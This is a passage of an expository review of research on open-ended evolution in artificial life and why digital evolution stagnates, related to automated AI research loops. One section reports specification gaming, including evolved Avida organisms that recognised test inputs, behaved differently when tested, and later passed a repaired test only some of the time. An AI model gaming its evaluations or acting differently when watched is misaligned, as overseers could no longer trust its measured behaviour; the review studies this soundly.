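In 2001 Channon reported that his own system, Geb, had passed the test. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to its genes and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The network can make the agent turn, move forward, or mate with or kill the agent in front. Geb has no food and no score, so which genes spread depends on what the agents do to one another. Channon counted parts of the genetic rules for growing the network as components, and included only the rules that an agent used.

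In a typical run of Geb, with six million time steps and more than 580 million births, new activity stayed positive and mean activity rose far above the shadow's. Diversity was bounded, as Channon had expected in such a small world. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this combination in a footnote but never observed it. Channon placed Geb in a new subdivision of class 3 because total activity grew without bound.

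Seventeen of Channon's twenty runs behaved this way. Two others effectively ended in extinction. In the remaining run, the only surviving species never reproduced or moved forward, and just kept turning and trying to kill. Channon blamed the small population, which had room for only one or two species at a time.

Channon then listed two weaknesses in the test, one of which was its use of the mean. In the world with three genotypes, suppose that A survives for ever while B and C give way to a stream of short-lived newcomers, so that the counters at step 100 are 100, 4 and 1. Mean activity has risen from 5 at step 10 to 35, and if the pattern continues it will reach 335 by step 1,000. If new activity also stays positive, the test would put this world in the same subdivision of class 3 as Geb, although its only lasting genotype dates from step 1. The median counter is 4 at all three steps, so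 he proposed using the median instead.

Channon was also concerned that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow population no longer resembles the real one, so it is a poor guide to how chance would affect the real one. When he subtracted the shadow's median from Geb's, the result looked bounded. But he distrusted the shadow equally whether the comparison favoured Geb or not, and he called the results inconclusive.

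Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, reports a repaired test. Every thousand steps, he reset the shadow to an exact copy of the real population, including its history. He also made the comparison separately for each component. A component gains a point if it is present in the real run but missing from the shadow, and loses a point in the opposite case. Its adaptive activity is therefore

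$$a_i^N(t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \left(\Delta_i^R(\tau) - \Delta_i^S(\tau)\right),$$

where $\Delta_i^R$ and $\Delta_i^S$ are 1 if the component is present in the real run and in the shadow respectively, and 0 if it is not. As before, components missing from the real run count as zero.

Geb passed again. In fifteen of twenty new runs, total, mean and median activity all kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Three runs effectively ended in extinction, and two stagnated when the only species stopped reproducing. Channon also describes how Stout and Spector tried to break the revised test with systems that nobody would consider lifelike. They tried random drift, fixed fitness functions and fitness functions that changed at intervals, but none reached class 3.

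But the median, like the mean, can rise indefinitely. Dolson and colleagues point out that this happens if just over half the components persist unchanged, as they might in a stable ecosystem. In the three-genotype world, if B survives along with A, the median at step 100 is 94.

Channon could describe the early species in Geb, including "rebels" that turn towards members of the dominant species and attack them. Later organisms had networks too complicated to interpret, so he could say little more than that these organisms differed from earlier ones.

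### Four scores instead of a verdict

The MODES toolbox, which Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, gives a system four separate scores instead of assigning it to a class. First, a persistence filter removes short-lived mutants: the researchers label every lineage, wait a set number of generations, and keep only the components that still have descendants. They also disable each position in a genome in turn and ignore the positions that make no difference to fitness or reduce it. The scores are then:

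- **Change**: how many of the components that pass the filter did not pass it at the previous check.
- **Novelty**: how many have never passed it before.
- **Complexity**: the largest number of useful positions in any component that passes.
- **Ecology**: how many types coexist and how evenly, as measured by Shannon entropy, $-\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the share of component $c$. Two equally common types score 1, and four score 2.

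If components X and Y pass at the first check, X and Z at the second, and X and Y again at the third, change is 1 at both the second and third checks. Novelty is 1 at the second check but 0 at the third, because Y already passed at the first. High change with low novelty is therefore a sign that a population is cycling through old forms.

Dolson and colleagues tried the scores on NK landscapes, which assign a fitness to every string of $N$ bits. The contribution of each bit depends on $K$ neighbouring bits, and a higher $K$ makes the landscape more rugged, with more separate peaks. The baseline had 200 strings with $N = 20$ and $K = 3$. It stagnated, as they expected: change was close to zero at the end, and all but one of the runs had stopped producing novelty. They then altered one condition at a time:

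| Treatment | Change | Novelty at the end | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate doubled | Higher | Higher | No clear rise |
| Population of 20 instead of 200 | Higher | No clear rise | No clear rise |
| Fitness sharing, in which similar strings lower each other's fitness | Higher | No clear rise | Higher |
| Switching between two landscapes every 500 generations | Brief spikes | No clear rise | No clear rise |

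Novelty declined over time at every mutation rate. It was bound to run out, since only about a million different 20-bit strings exist. Dolson and colleagues attribute the extra novelty at the highest mutation rate to drift, which let new lineages survive past the filter's time threshold. Complexity fell at that rate because frequent mutations made it harder to stay on a fitness peak. Fitness sharing raised change but not novelty, presumably because the strings kept returning to earlier forms.

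They also ran Avida, both in an empty environment that rewarded only efficient copying and in one called Logic 9 that rewarded logical operations. Novelty gradually declined in both environments, though more slowly than on the NK landscapes. It closely matched change, so there was little cycling. In the empty environment, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as simpler code outcompeted more complex code. Under Logic 9, complexity still seemed to be rising at the end, so whether Avida appeared to be slowing down there depended on whether one measured novelty or complexity.

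In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), Channon objects that the persistence filter is no substitute for a shadow, because components can persist without being useful. For example, the high mutation rate raised novelty through drift. Dolson and colleagues had acknowledged that their filter lets some drift through, but they saw this mainly as an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution. They also wanted a method that researchers could easily apply to many systems, and a shadow is hard to build for some of them.

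The two sides also differ on what "unbounded" means. Dolson and colleagues warn against judging whether a line has levelled off by looking at a graph. They recommend finding the curve that best fits the data and checking whether it has an upper limit, as Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski did with their bacteria. Growth that keeps slowing but has no upper limit is unbounded by this rule but bounded by the 1998 definition.

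### A simple system said to meet every requirement

In 2019 Hintze presented a model that, he argued, met all the requirements for open-ended evolution that other researchers had proposed. As Taylor describes it in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020), each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path set by its genome, a sequence of the symbols "left", "right" and "forward". It scores points for every square it crosses, and more for squares that few other agents cross.

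Hintze measured complexity as the size of a genome after compression, and found that it grew exponentially. Separate runs also became increasingly different from one another. Yet only more and more complicated walks had evolved, and Hintze acknowledged that the behaviour was underwhelming. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on better definitions of complexity and diversity instead of seeking open-endedness for its own sake.

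Taylor welcomes better definitions but rejects the rest of this conclusion. He points out that Tierra produced complex and diverse organisms early on, and that people started studying open-endedness because Tierra then stopped innovating. Reaching some level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate.

Taylor distinguishes *exploratory* novelty, which is more of the same, from *expansive* and *transformational* novelty, which open up possibilities the system did not have before. Hintze's agents can produce only exploratory novelty, because the symbol "left" always means a left turn and the grid has no physics through which a genome could acquire a new effect. Other agents' paths affect an agent's score, but the scoring rule cannot evolve. Taylor also disputes that the model meets the requirements he set out in 2015, though his reply doesn't depend on this.

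Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues similarly define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing novelties that a researcher's existing model of the system cannot describe. New combinations within the model are not enough. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of the field, calls open-endedness "extremely hard to achieve" by this standard. Each innovation enlarges the space of possibilities, but exploring that larger space counts only as variation, so the system soon needs another innovation. Hintze's model would count as open-ended by the requirements he collected, but apparently not by this definition.

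### Defining novelty by what an observer can learn

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, drop the condition that the system has to evolve. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, programs or designs, without intervening. The observer keeps updating a statistical model of what the system will produce. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ from what the system had produced by an earlier time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

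- **Novelty**: with $t$ fixed, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, so the error keeps reaching new heights as $T$ moves further into the future.
- **Learnability**: with $T$ fixed, the error falls as $t$ increases, so seeing more of the history makes the artifact easier to predict.

A melody that repeats endlessly is learnable but soon stops being novel. Random digits are neither learnable nor novel, because each digit is equally hard to guess however far ahead it is and however many digits the observer has seen.

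This definition applies as readily to an AI system as to a digital organism, and it does not require a shadow or a choice between genes and species. But the result depends on the observer. A system might be open-ended for a beginner but not for an expert who can already predict everything it makes. Neither condition requires the artifacts to be useful, so an AI research loop could in principle satisfy both without producing a better AI system.

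### The 2024 procedure and a recent test

Channon's 2024 paper combines several of these methods into a procedure for detecting the "ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions", which workshop participants had named Tokyo type 1. It has five steps:

1. Compute total activity without a shadow, and stop if it is bounded.
2. Run a shadow that resets regularly, and compute each component's adaptive activity.
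3. Check that new activity stays positive and that total and median activity grow without bound.
4. Check whether diversity and complexity can keep growing as the limits on the system's size rise.
5. Determine how fast they grow as those limits rise.

An entity counts as "interesting" if it contains a new component whose adaptive activity is higher than chance would explain. This definition makes interestingness measurable, but it excludes anything new that gives no advantage. By Channon's count, only the biosphere, Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler had passed the first step, and Geb was the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the third.

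A more recent attempt, *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026), used the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents move around a grid and eat one another. The simulation ran 20 times, for two million steps each. Total activity looked unbounded in eight runs and bounded in four, and the other eight were unclear. None of the runs passed the third step. New activity was almost always zero, and total and median activity tended to fall below zero once the shadow's activity was subtracted. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection kept a wider variety of genes alive in the shadow than natural selection did in the real run.

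A "gene" in this study was a single value of a trait, such as a speed of 3. The researchers note that counting individuals or species instead, using a larger map, or changing the energy supply might have produced a different result. They also classified the curves by eye and say that a more systematic method would be better.

Passing every step would still not show whether inventions build on one another. Borg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that the activity statistics do not distinguish cumulative evolution from evolution that only replaces or recombines what already exists. If complex inventions depend on earlier ones, a system could keep replacing simple inventions forever without reaching a complex one.

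### What the dispute does to the claim of stagnation

Most critics of these measures complain that they are too easy to pass. Maley's parasites and Hintze's walkers did well on formal criteria without producing anything their own creators found impressive. Stricter criteria would classify more systems as stagnant, so these complaints do little to weaken the claim that artificial life stagnates.

The statistics can also make a system look more stagnant than it is. They can miss rapid turnover, and they cannot directly detect a kind of component that the researcher did not think to count. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged the second limitation as the "emergence" problem. They argued that a major innovation would usually leave traces at other levels too, much as the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types, and they saw no such traces in Echo.

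Geb is the main counterexample to the claim that every artificial life system stagnates. It passed a test that Stout and Spector had failed to break, so the claim is false by that standard. But the evidence comes from a few dozen runs of a very small world, and nobody can interpret the later inventions. Channon himself co-wrote *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), which concluded that the degree of open-endedness in biological evolution "remains out of reach" of artificial life models.

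There are also few systems to compare. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable agreement about the signs of open-ended evolution but a shortage of good examples. They also see a need for measures designed for particular systems, alongside general ones.

The first premise of the argument about AI therefore holds for most but not all of the artificial life systems tested, and whether it holds for a given system depends partly on what researchers chose to count. The same is true of AI research loops, where counting accepted changes could give the opposite answer from counting new methods.

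## What causes digital evolution to stagnate?

Activity statistics and MODES scores can show that a digital world has stopped producing anything new, but not why. The cause matters because the second premise of the argument about AI is that stagnation comes from general features of closed loops. If a world stalled because of how its programs were built, an AI loop built differently might not have the same problem.

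*What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?* (Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria) proposes that researchers measure the obstacles to continued innovation instead of progress towards open-endedness, which is hard to define. *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems* (Dolson, 2019) sets out the hierarchy behind the proposal. A population has to keep changing before it can produce novelty, and it has to keep producing novelty before its complexity or diversity can grow indefinitely. At the top are shifts in individuality, in which several organisms combine into one. A system that fails at one level will also fail at the levels above it, so a population that has converged on a single genotype won't become more complex just because its genomes have room to grow.

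Dolson later concluded that obstacles and hallmarks of open-endedness are "two sides of the same coin", which is why the MODES toolbox scores hallmarks. But a low novelty score doesn't show why a system stagnated. To find out, researchers have to run the same world with and without the suspected cause and compare the results. They have done this for only some of the proposed causes, and have inferred the others from theory or from watching a system stall.

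### Missing stepping stones

The clearest experiment of this kind, *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), used Avida. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. A program could earn extra processor time by reading in 32-bit numbers and writing out the correct result of a logical function.

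Avida's language had only one logical instruction, "nand", which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which gives 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit and 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing a function that needed $n$ nand operations multiplied a program's speed by $2^n$, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

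The researchers then varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward. EQU itself always did.

| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

The populations without intermediate rewards failed to evolve EQU even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million where every function earned a reward. When mutations produced part of what EQU needs, selection did not favour it because it earned no reward. In one rewarded population analysed in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

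No particular stepping stone was essential. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 ways to leave out one or two of the eight simpler functions. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. EQU evolved because there were many routes to it and enough of them had rewards along the way.

In the population that the researchers analysed, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the winning line, and 18 of those changes had reduced fitness. The 110th destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers undid the 110th change, EQU disappeared, so it depended on the harmful mutation. They found the same thing in two other populations. A loop that builds only on its best version so far, as AIDE² does, would have discarded all three lines one step before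 EQU appeared.

This is strong evidence, because the runs differed only in their rewards and the effect was large. With no successes in 50 populations, the true success rate without intermediate rewards could be as high as about 6%, but that is far below 46%. Lenski and colleagues removed one, two or all eight of the intermediate rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how many a population can lose before it fails. They anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from useful parts, and replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to arise this way.

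A more important limitation is that the experiment explains why evolution failed to reach one specific function, but not why evolution in a digital world stops producing anything new. Tierra had no list of rewards to remove, so the claim that its evolution ran out of stepping stones is a guess.

### A world with no new ways to make a living

Even when Avida rewards every function on its list, a population can reach the end of that list. In the population that the researchers analysed, the winning lineage performed all nine functions by its 306th genetic change. After that, it could still become more efficient at copying itself, but Avida had no new functions left to reward.

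Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that no designer could write a list long enough, so the organisms themselves have to create new opportunities. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees. This is the second of four conditions that they think any open-ended system must meet:

1. Individuals must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce. Soros and Stanley call this the *minimal criterion*.
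2. New kinds of individual must create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals should limit their size or complexity.

They built a world called Chromaria to test these conditions. Each creature is a coloured shape controlled by a neural network. It senses the colours beneath and just ahead of it, moves around, and gets one attempt to plant itself. The attempt succeeds if the mix of colours in its body is close enough to the mix on the ground it senses. Every creature that plants itself successfully gets a turn to reproduce, so creatures don't compete directly.

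A planted body stays on the ground permanently, so each one can give later creatures a new colour to match. At first, the only colours to match are those of the borders and the white background. But the match doesn't have to be exact, so a creature slightly darker than the border can plant there, and an even darker one can later plant on top of it.

To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made planted creatures invisible to later ones. They ran five normal and five control runs in each of two worlds with different border colours, for 50,000 reproductions per run. In every normal run, the population spread into new places and colours, and in no control run did it do so. They also sampled each creature's position ten times during its life and calculated how much positions varied among creatures:

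| Border colours | Creatures can sense each other | Creatures cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 1,273 | 380 |
| Magenta and blue | 1,579 | 625 |

The difference is large and consistent, but the experiment's design produces part of it, because hiding the planted creatures directly reduces the number of places where a newcomer can plant. The numbers also measure how widely creatures travelled, not whether their behaviour kept getting more novel. Soros and Stanley claim only "initial hints" of open-ended evolution in the normal runs. The experiment therefore shows that removing opportunities can stop innovation in Chromaria, but it doesn't show that supplying them keeps innovation going indefinitely.

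### A test that is too strict, or missing

The first condition leaves open how hard the minimal criterion should be to meet. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied how close a colour match Chromaria required and ran it for much longer, with 350,000 reproductions per run. They divided the possible body colours into 216 groups and counted how many the creatures reached.

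| Match required | Runs | Colour groups reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 on average | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour, but less order |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Chaos at first, then the world stopped changing |

Under the strict criterion, creatures that differed much from the original magenta and blue could not plant, so the population stayed close to where it started. Many creatures still planted successfully, and the success rate rose over time. A test can therefore have a high pass rate and still leave little room for innovation.

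The runs without a criterion stalled for a different reason. Every creature had offspring whatever it did, so selection no longer removed mutations that damaged its behaviour. Eventually the whole breeding population lost the ability even to try planting, and crashing into walls became common. The visible world stopped changing, but the creatures' colours remained as varied as ever, so a researcher who measured only colour would have concluded that these were the most diverse runs in the study.

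According to Dolson, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) tested the first three conditions by removing them and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depend on all three. Unlimited size was not among them. All of these results come from one small, unusual world that its creators designed to meet their own conditions, so other worlds may have different requirements.

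Lenski's bacteria are a reason for caution here. He made their environment as simple as possible to limit the opportunity for new functions and complicated ecological relationships. On the website of his long-term experiment, The LTEE, he writes that the bacteria have "proven me wrong" by finding new ways to live in their flasks. An environment that looks simple to its designer may therefore still offer plenty of opportunities, at least if it is made of real chemicals.

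### A fixed space of possible forms

Taylor's explanation for the difference between flasks and simulations is that chemistry has far more in it for evolution to discover. In his 2015 paper, Taylor lists five requirements that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient for open-ended evolution:

1. Individuals survive reliably enough to reproduce.
2. The medium allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
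3. Individuals can have offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations often lead from one viable individual to another.
5. Something keeps driving evolution onwards.

These requirements can conflict. Tierra and Avida meet the first by preventing programs from overwriting each other, and Taylor credits this protection with making long runs possible. But it also isolates the programs, which limits the interactions that the second and fifth requirements depend on.

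Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, works out in more detail how a system gets stuck. He breaks evolution into three functions, which can be simplified as

$$p = M(g, c), \qquad s = E(p, c), \qquad g' = R(p).$$

$M$ builds an organism $p$ from its genome $g$ in surroundings $c$, which include other organisms. $E$ determines the organism's reproductive success, $s$, and $R$ produces the offspring's genome, $g'$, with some variation. If organisms don't interact and $E$ and $R$ never change, the population reaches a local optimum, where no available mutation increases reproductive success, and evolution stops.

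Letting organisms modify $R$ or $M$, for example by evolving their own mutation rates, can free the population from a local optimum. But if $E$ stays fixed, evolution halts once every organism has reached the best possible fitness. For evolution to continue, the results of $E$ must keep changing, as they do when rivals evolve or organisms alter their surroundings.

Taylor concludes, more surprisingly, that even this produces only exploratory novelty, because the population is still moving within the same space of possible forms. In a world of simulated animals, a new limb length would be exploratory. Walking on legs might be expansive if earlier animals could only slither, and flight might be transformational if they had all lived on the ground.

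He attributes these bigger steps partly to components that have more than one kind of property. The bones in a mammal's middle ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones, which happened to carry vibrations as well as bear loads. Instructions in Tierra have no such hidden properties, and neither does "left" in Hintze's model.

This explanation is persuasive, but it rests on argument and examples from biology, not on an experiment. A fixed space can also be very large. With 26 possible instructions in each of 50 positions, Avida has about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ genomes of the ancestor's length alone. A population in the EQU experiment tested around ten million genomes. Taylor accepts that evolution could explore a fixed space of this size for longer than the universe will last.

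So when novelty declines in Avida, as the MODES scores indicate, the population can't have run out of genomes to try. It may have run out of behaviours that affect reproduction, which would be hard to distinguish from a lack of new opportunities. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the components of a world more properties while keeping its rewards and interactions the same, then see whether new kinds of organism appeared.

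### Changes that never reach the output

Evolution can also stall while improvements are still possible, because selection can't act on the steps towards them. Langdon worked out why changes deep inside large programs so often had no effect in his long genetic programming runs. Each program is a tree. Numbers enter at the leaves, each node combines the results from the nodes below it, and the root gives the answer.

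Nearly every operation in such a tree destroys information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 make 8, and later steps receive only the 8, so a mutation that changes the first sum to the second has no effect on them. Multiplying by zero destroys even more, since the result is zero whatever the other number is. A mutation near the leaves can change the answer, and therefore the program's fitness, only if its effect survives every operation between it and the root.

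*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how often this happens. Langdon evolved programs to generate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He ran ten populations of 50,000 programs for 1,000 generations each and took one large program from each run. At each of the 487,186 nodes in these ten programs, he replaced the correct value with a random integer on each of 20 test cases and checked whether the program's answer changed.

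In 99.7% of the 9.7 million trials, the error disappeared before reaching the program's output. The size of the error made little difference, since adding 1 to the correct value gave almost the same result as replacing it with a random number. Depth mattered far more. The share of errors that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels they had to pass through, at a rate between $e^{-d/3}$ and $e^{-d/5}$ for $d$ levels. At those rates, 14 to 23 levels cut the share a hundredfold, and most of the programs were hundreds of levels deep.

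In the smallest program, which had 771 nodes and 33 levels, errors at about 7.5% of the nodes affected at least one answer, compared with about 0.03% in a program with 53,305 nodes and 485 levels. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes an extreme case in programs that work with true and false values, where some evolved nodes always gave the same output, so nothing in the branches below them could affect the result.

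*Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) links stagnation to mutations that have no effect on fitness. Selection can't distinguish good ones from bad ones, so evolution becomes a random walk. The paper proposes, but doesn't test, building large systems out of many shallow programs so that most mutations are within 10 to 100 levels of the environment.

The evidence for this cause is uneven. Langdon showed directly that errors die out, but he disturbed running programs instead of mutating their code, and he didn't show that evolution speeds up again when programs are kept shallow. In other work, he reports that fitness improves more slowly as huge programs become more robust, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

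The problem is also much less general than his percentages might suggest, because it depends on deep nesting and on programs that affect the world only through their final answer. Avida's programs are short, and more than half of the instructions in the EQU program that Lenski's group analysed were essential to EQU. Mutations there had plenty of visible effects, so this problem is probably not what slows innovation in Avida.

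### Rivals that go in circles or lose contact

Coevolution, in which organisms evolve in response to each other, could counter stagnation because every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem. Taylor includes it among the sources of continued drive, but notes that some kinds of drive cause change without increasing complexity.

Competition can cycle through the same types if no type beats all the others. Suppose each member of a population plays rock, paper, scissors and always makes the same move. When everyone plays rock, a mutant that plays paper wins every game and takes over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new type beats the one it replaced, but after three takeovers the population is back where it began. A researcher would have to test new winners against old ones to notice the cycle.

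Rivals can also stop driving each other's evolution when one side gets too far ahead. Suppose a parasite must match at least eight of its host's ten features to reproduce, but the hosts have changed so much that every parasite now matches between two and five. A mutant that matches six is closer than the others but still can't reproduce, so selection can't favour it. The hosts are no longer under pressure to improve either.

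Contact between species ends when one side dies out, as Tierra's parasites did, or when only one species is left, as in the Geb runs that stagnated. Channon thought those runs stagnated because the population was too small, but this was his interpretation of what he saw, not the result of an experiment with larger worlds.

Chromaria's control runs come closest to a test, since they show that innovation can stop when organisms no longer affect each other's chances. They don't test cycling, though, because Chromaria has no predators, parasites or direct contests. The logic of both failures is sound, but it is unclear how often they cause artificial worlds to stagnate.

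### High scores without the intended ability

When a designer chooses the score, evolution may find a way to raise it that is unrelated to what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of such cases from researchers. In one, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to move quickly across the ground. Instead of legs, some evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached a high speed during the test by falling over. Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

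In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop Avida's organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

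Soros and colleagues saw a milder version in Chromaria. The creatures had colour sensors for finding a suitable place to plant, but late in runs with the moderate criterion, some ignored colour. They moved in a smooth arc and planted when they faced a certain direction, apparently because the ground had become so colourful that direction was a more reliable guide.

Exploits like these stop progress only in the ability the designer cares about. Fitness may keep rising, and the exploit itself may be inventive. Sims's creatures would not necessarily have stayed stuck, since some falling body might have led to a better way of moving. But once an exploit scores higher than the first clumsy attempts at the intended task, selection removes those attempts, and better solutions can no longer evolve from them.

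The stories show that exploits happen in many systems, but not how common they are, because researchers remember and share the surprising cases. When a designer fixes a test and the unwanted behaviour disappears, that is good evidence that the old test caused it, although Ofria's experience shows that a repaired test may have its own loophole.

### How general are these causes?

The experiments only partly support the second premise. Each one points to a specific feature that was missing or badly set, and none shows that a loop stagnates simply because no human makes choices inside it. In Avida and Chromaria, changing the feature at fault made a large difference without human intervention during the run. An automated loop could have the same faults, but only if it shared the conditions that produce them.

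The causes can also occur together, and removing one may expose another. Relaxing Chromaria's strict criterion let evolution explore more, but removing it led to a different kind of stagnation. Fixing one cause is therefore weak evidence that a system will keep producing new things.

| Cause | Evidence | A loop is at risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing stepping stones | Controlled removal: EQU evolved in 23 of 50 Avida populations with all simpler rewards and in 0 of 50 with none | Its goal needs several parts, and it discards them until they all work together |
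| No new opportunities | Controlled removal in Chromaria; the bacteria show that a simple-looking environment can still have opportunities | Its results never create new problems or new ways to succeed |
| A test that is too strict | Controlled variation in Chromaria | It rejects almost anything unlike what it already has |
| No effective test | Controlled removal in Chromaria | It keeps variants whether or not they work |
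| A fixed space of forms | Inferred from theory and from comparison with biology | It can only rearrange components whose effects never change |
| Changes that never reach the output | Loss of errors measured directly; its role in stagnation inferred | Most changes are buried under many steps, and it scores only the final result |
| Rivals that cycle or lose contact | Inferred from the logic of contests and from a few stalled runs | It scores candidates only against current rivals, or one side wins every time |
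| Scores met without the intended ability | Case reports, some with a repaired test | A shortcut scores higher than early attempts at the real task |

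## Which changes kept digital evolution inventing for longer?

Each cause of stagnation suggests a remedy. An algorithm could store the stepping stones that selection discards, and a world that runs out of opportunities could evolve along with its inhabitants. Researchers have tried both remedies. They have also built much larger worlds and used AI models to select what is worth keeping. Several of these changes clearly prolonged invention, but in most cases the limit moved to some part of the system that people still designed, such as the way it described behaviour or the kinds of obstacle it could build. Prolonged invention alone therefore doesn't refute the fourth premise of the argument about AI, that no known remedy removes the causes of stagnation.

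### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised novelty search, which ignores performance and breeds whatever behaves differently from what came before. The researcher first decides how to describe behaviour, for example by where a robot ends up. The algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they appeared, and it scores each newcomer $x$ by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, in the archive and the current population:

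$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 10 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres scores $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$, while one that stops at 20 metres scores $(10+18)/2 = 14$. The second robot is much more likely to have offspring.

In a population of two-legged robots that can't walk, novelty search first rewards new ways of falling over. Once the robots have tried the easy ones, staying upright is one of the few new things left to do. Stanley and colleagues report that novelty search produced significantly better walkers, on average, than a conventional search that selected the best walkers.

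The inventors also tested novelty search in a maze with dead ends that led close to the goal. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Breeding the robots that finished nearest the goal solved it in 3, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. But when the inventors removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and breeding by distance in 2. A robot could now score well by wandering off to a spot no robot had reached before, without getting any better at solving mazes.

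Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, say that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. The maze results suggest that the number of measurements isn't itself the problem. Recording a robot's position 200 times per trial, which made each behaviour a list of 400 numbers, did no noticeable harm while the walls were in place. Removing the walls hurt the search because it made novel behaviour easy to produce.

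Novelty search keeps stepping stones that selecting for performance would discard, but it works best in a world confined enough that doing something new requires learning something. Such a world eventually runs out of new things to do. Stanley and Lehman themselves, writing with Soros, call novelty search and its early successors "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching", because a maze has only so many places to go and there are only so many sensible ways to walk.

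### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. The best-known is MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for tall, light robots, another for short, heavy ones, and so on. After filling some cells with random designs, the algorithm repeats three steps:

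1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's features and performance.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. Otherwise, discard it.

A slow robot can therefore survive as long as it is the fastest of its kind, and its descendants may become the best in another cell. The Avida mutation that halved a program's fitness one step before EQU appeared would have survived in such an archive if the mutated program had landed in an empty cell. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than algorithms that search only for the best one, though they described their experiments as preliminary.

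The archive takes a lot of computing. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. The grid also grows quickly as the user adds features. With each feature divided into ten ranges, three features make 1,000 cells and six make a million.

The third step determines what happens when the archive fills up. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the two usual measures of progress. Coverage is the share of cells that are occupied, and the QD-score is the sum of the occupants' performance scores. Once every reachable cell is occupied, coverage can't rise, and the QD-score can rise only when a design beats another of the same kind. If no design can score above $f_{max}$ and there are $N$ cells, the QD-score can't exceed $N f_{max}$. A full archive is still a good optimiser,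 but it can't register a kind of design that its features don't distinguish.

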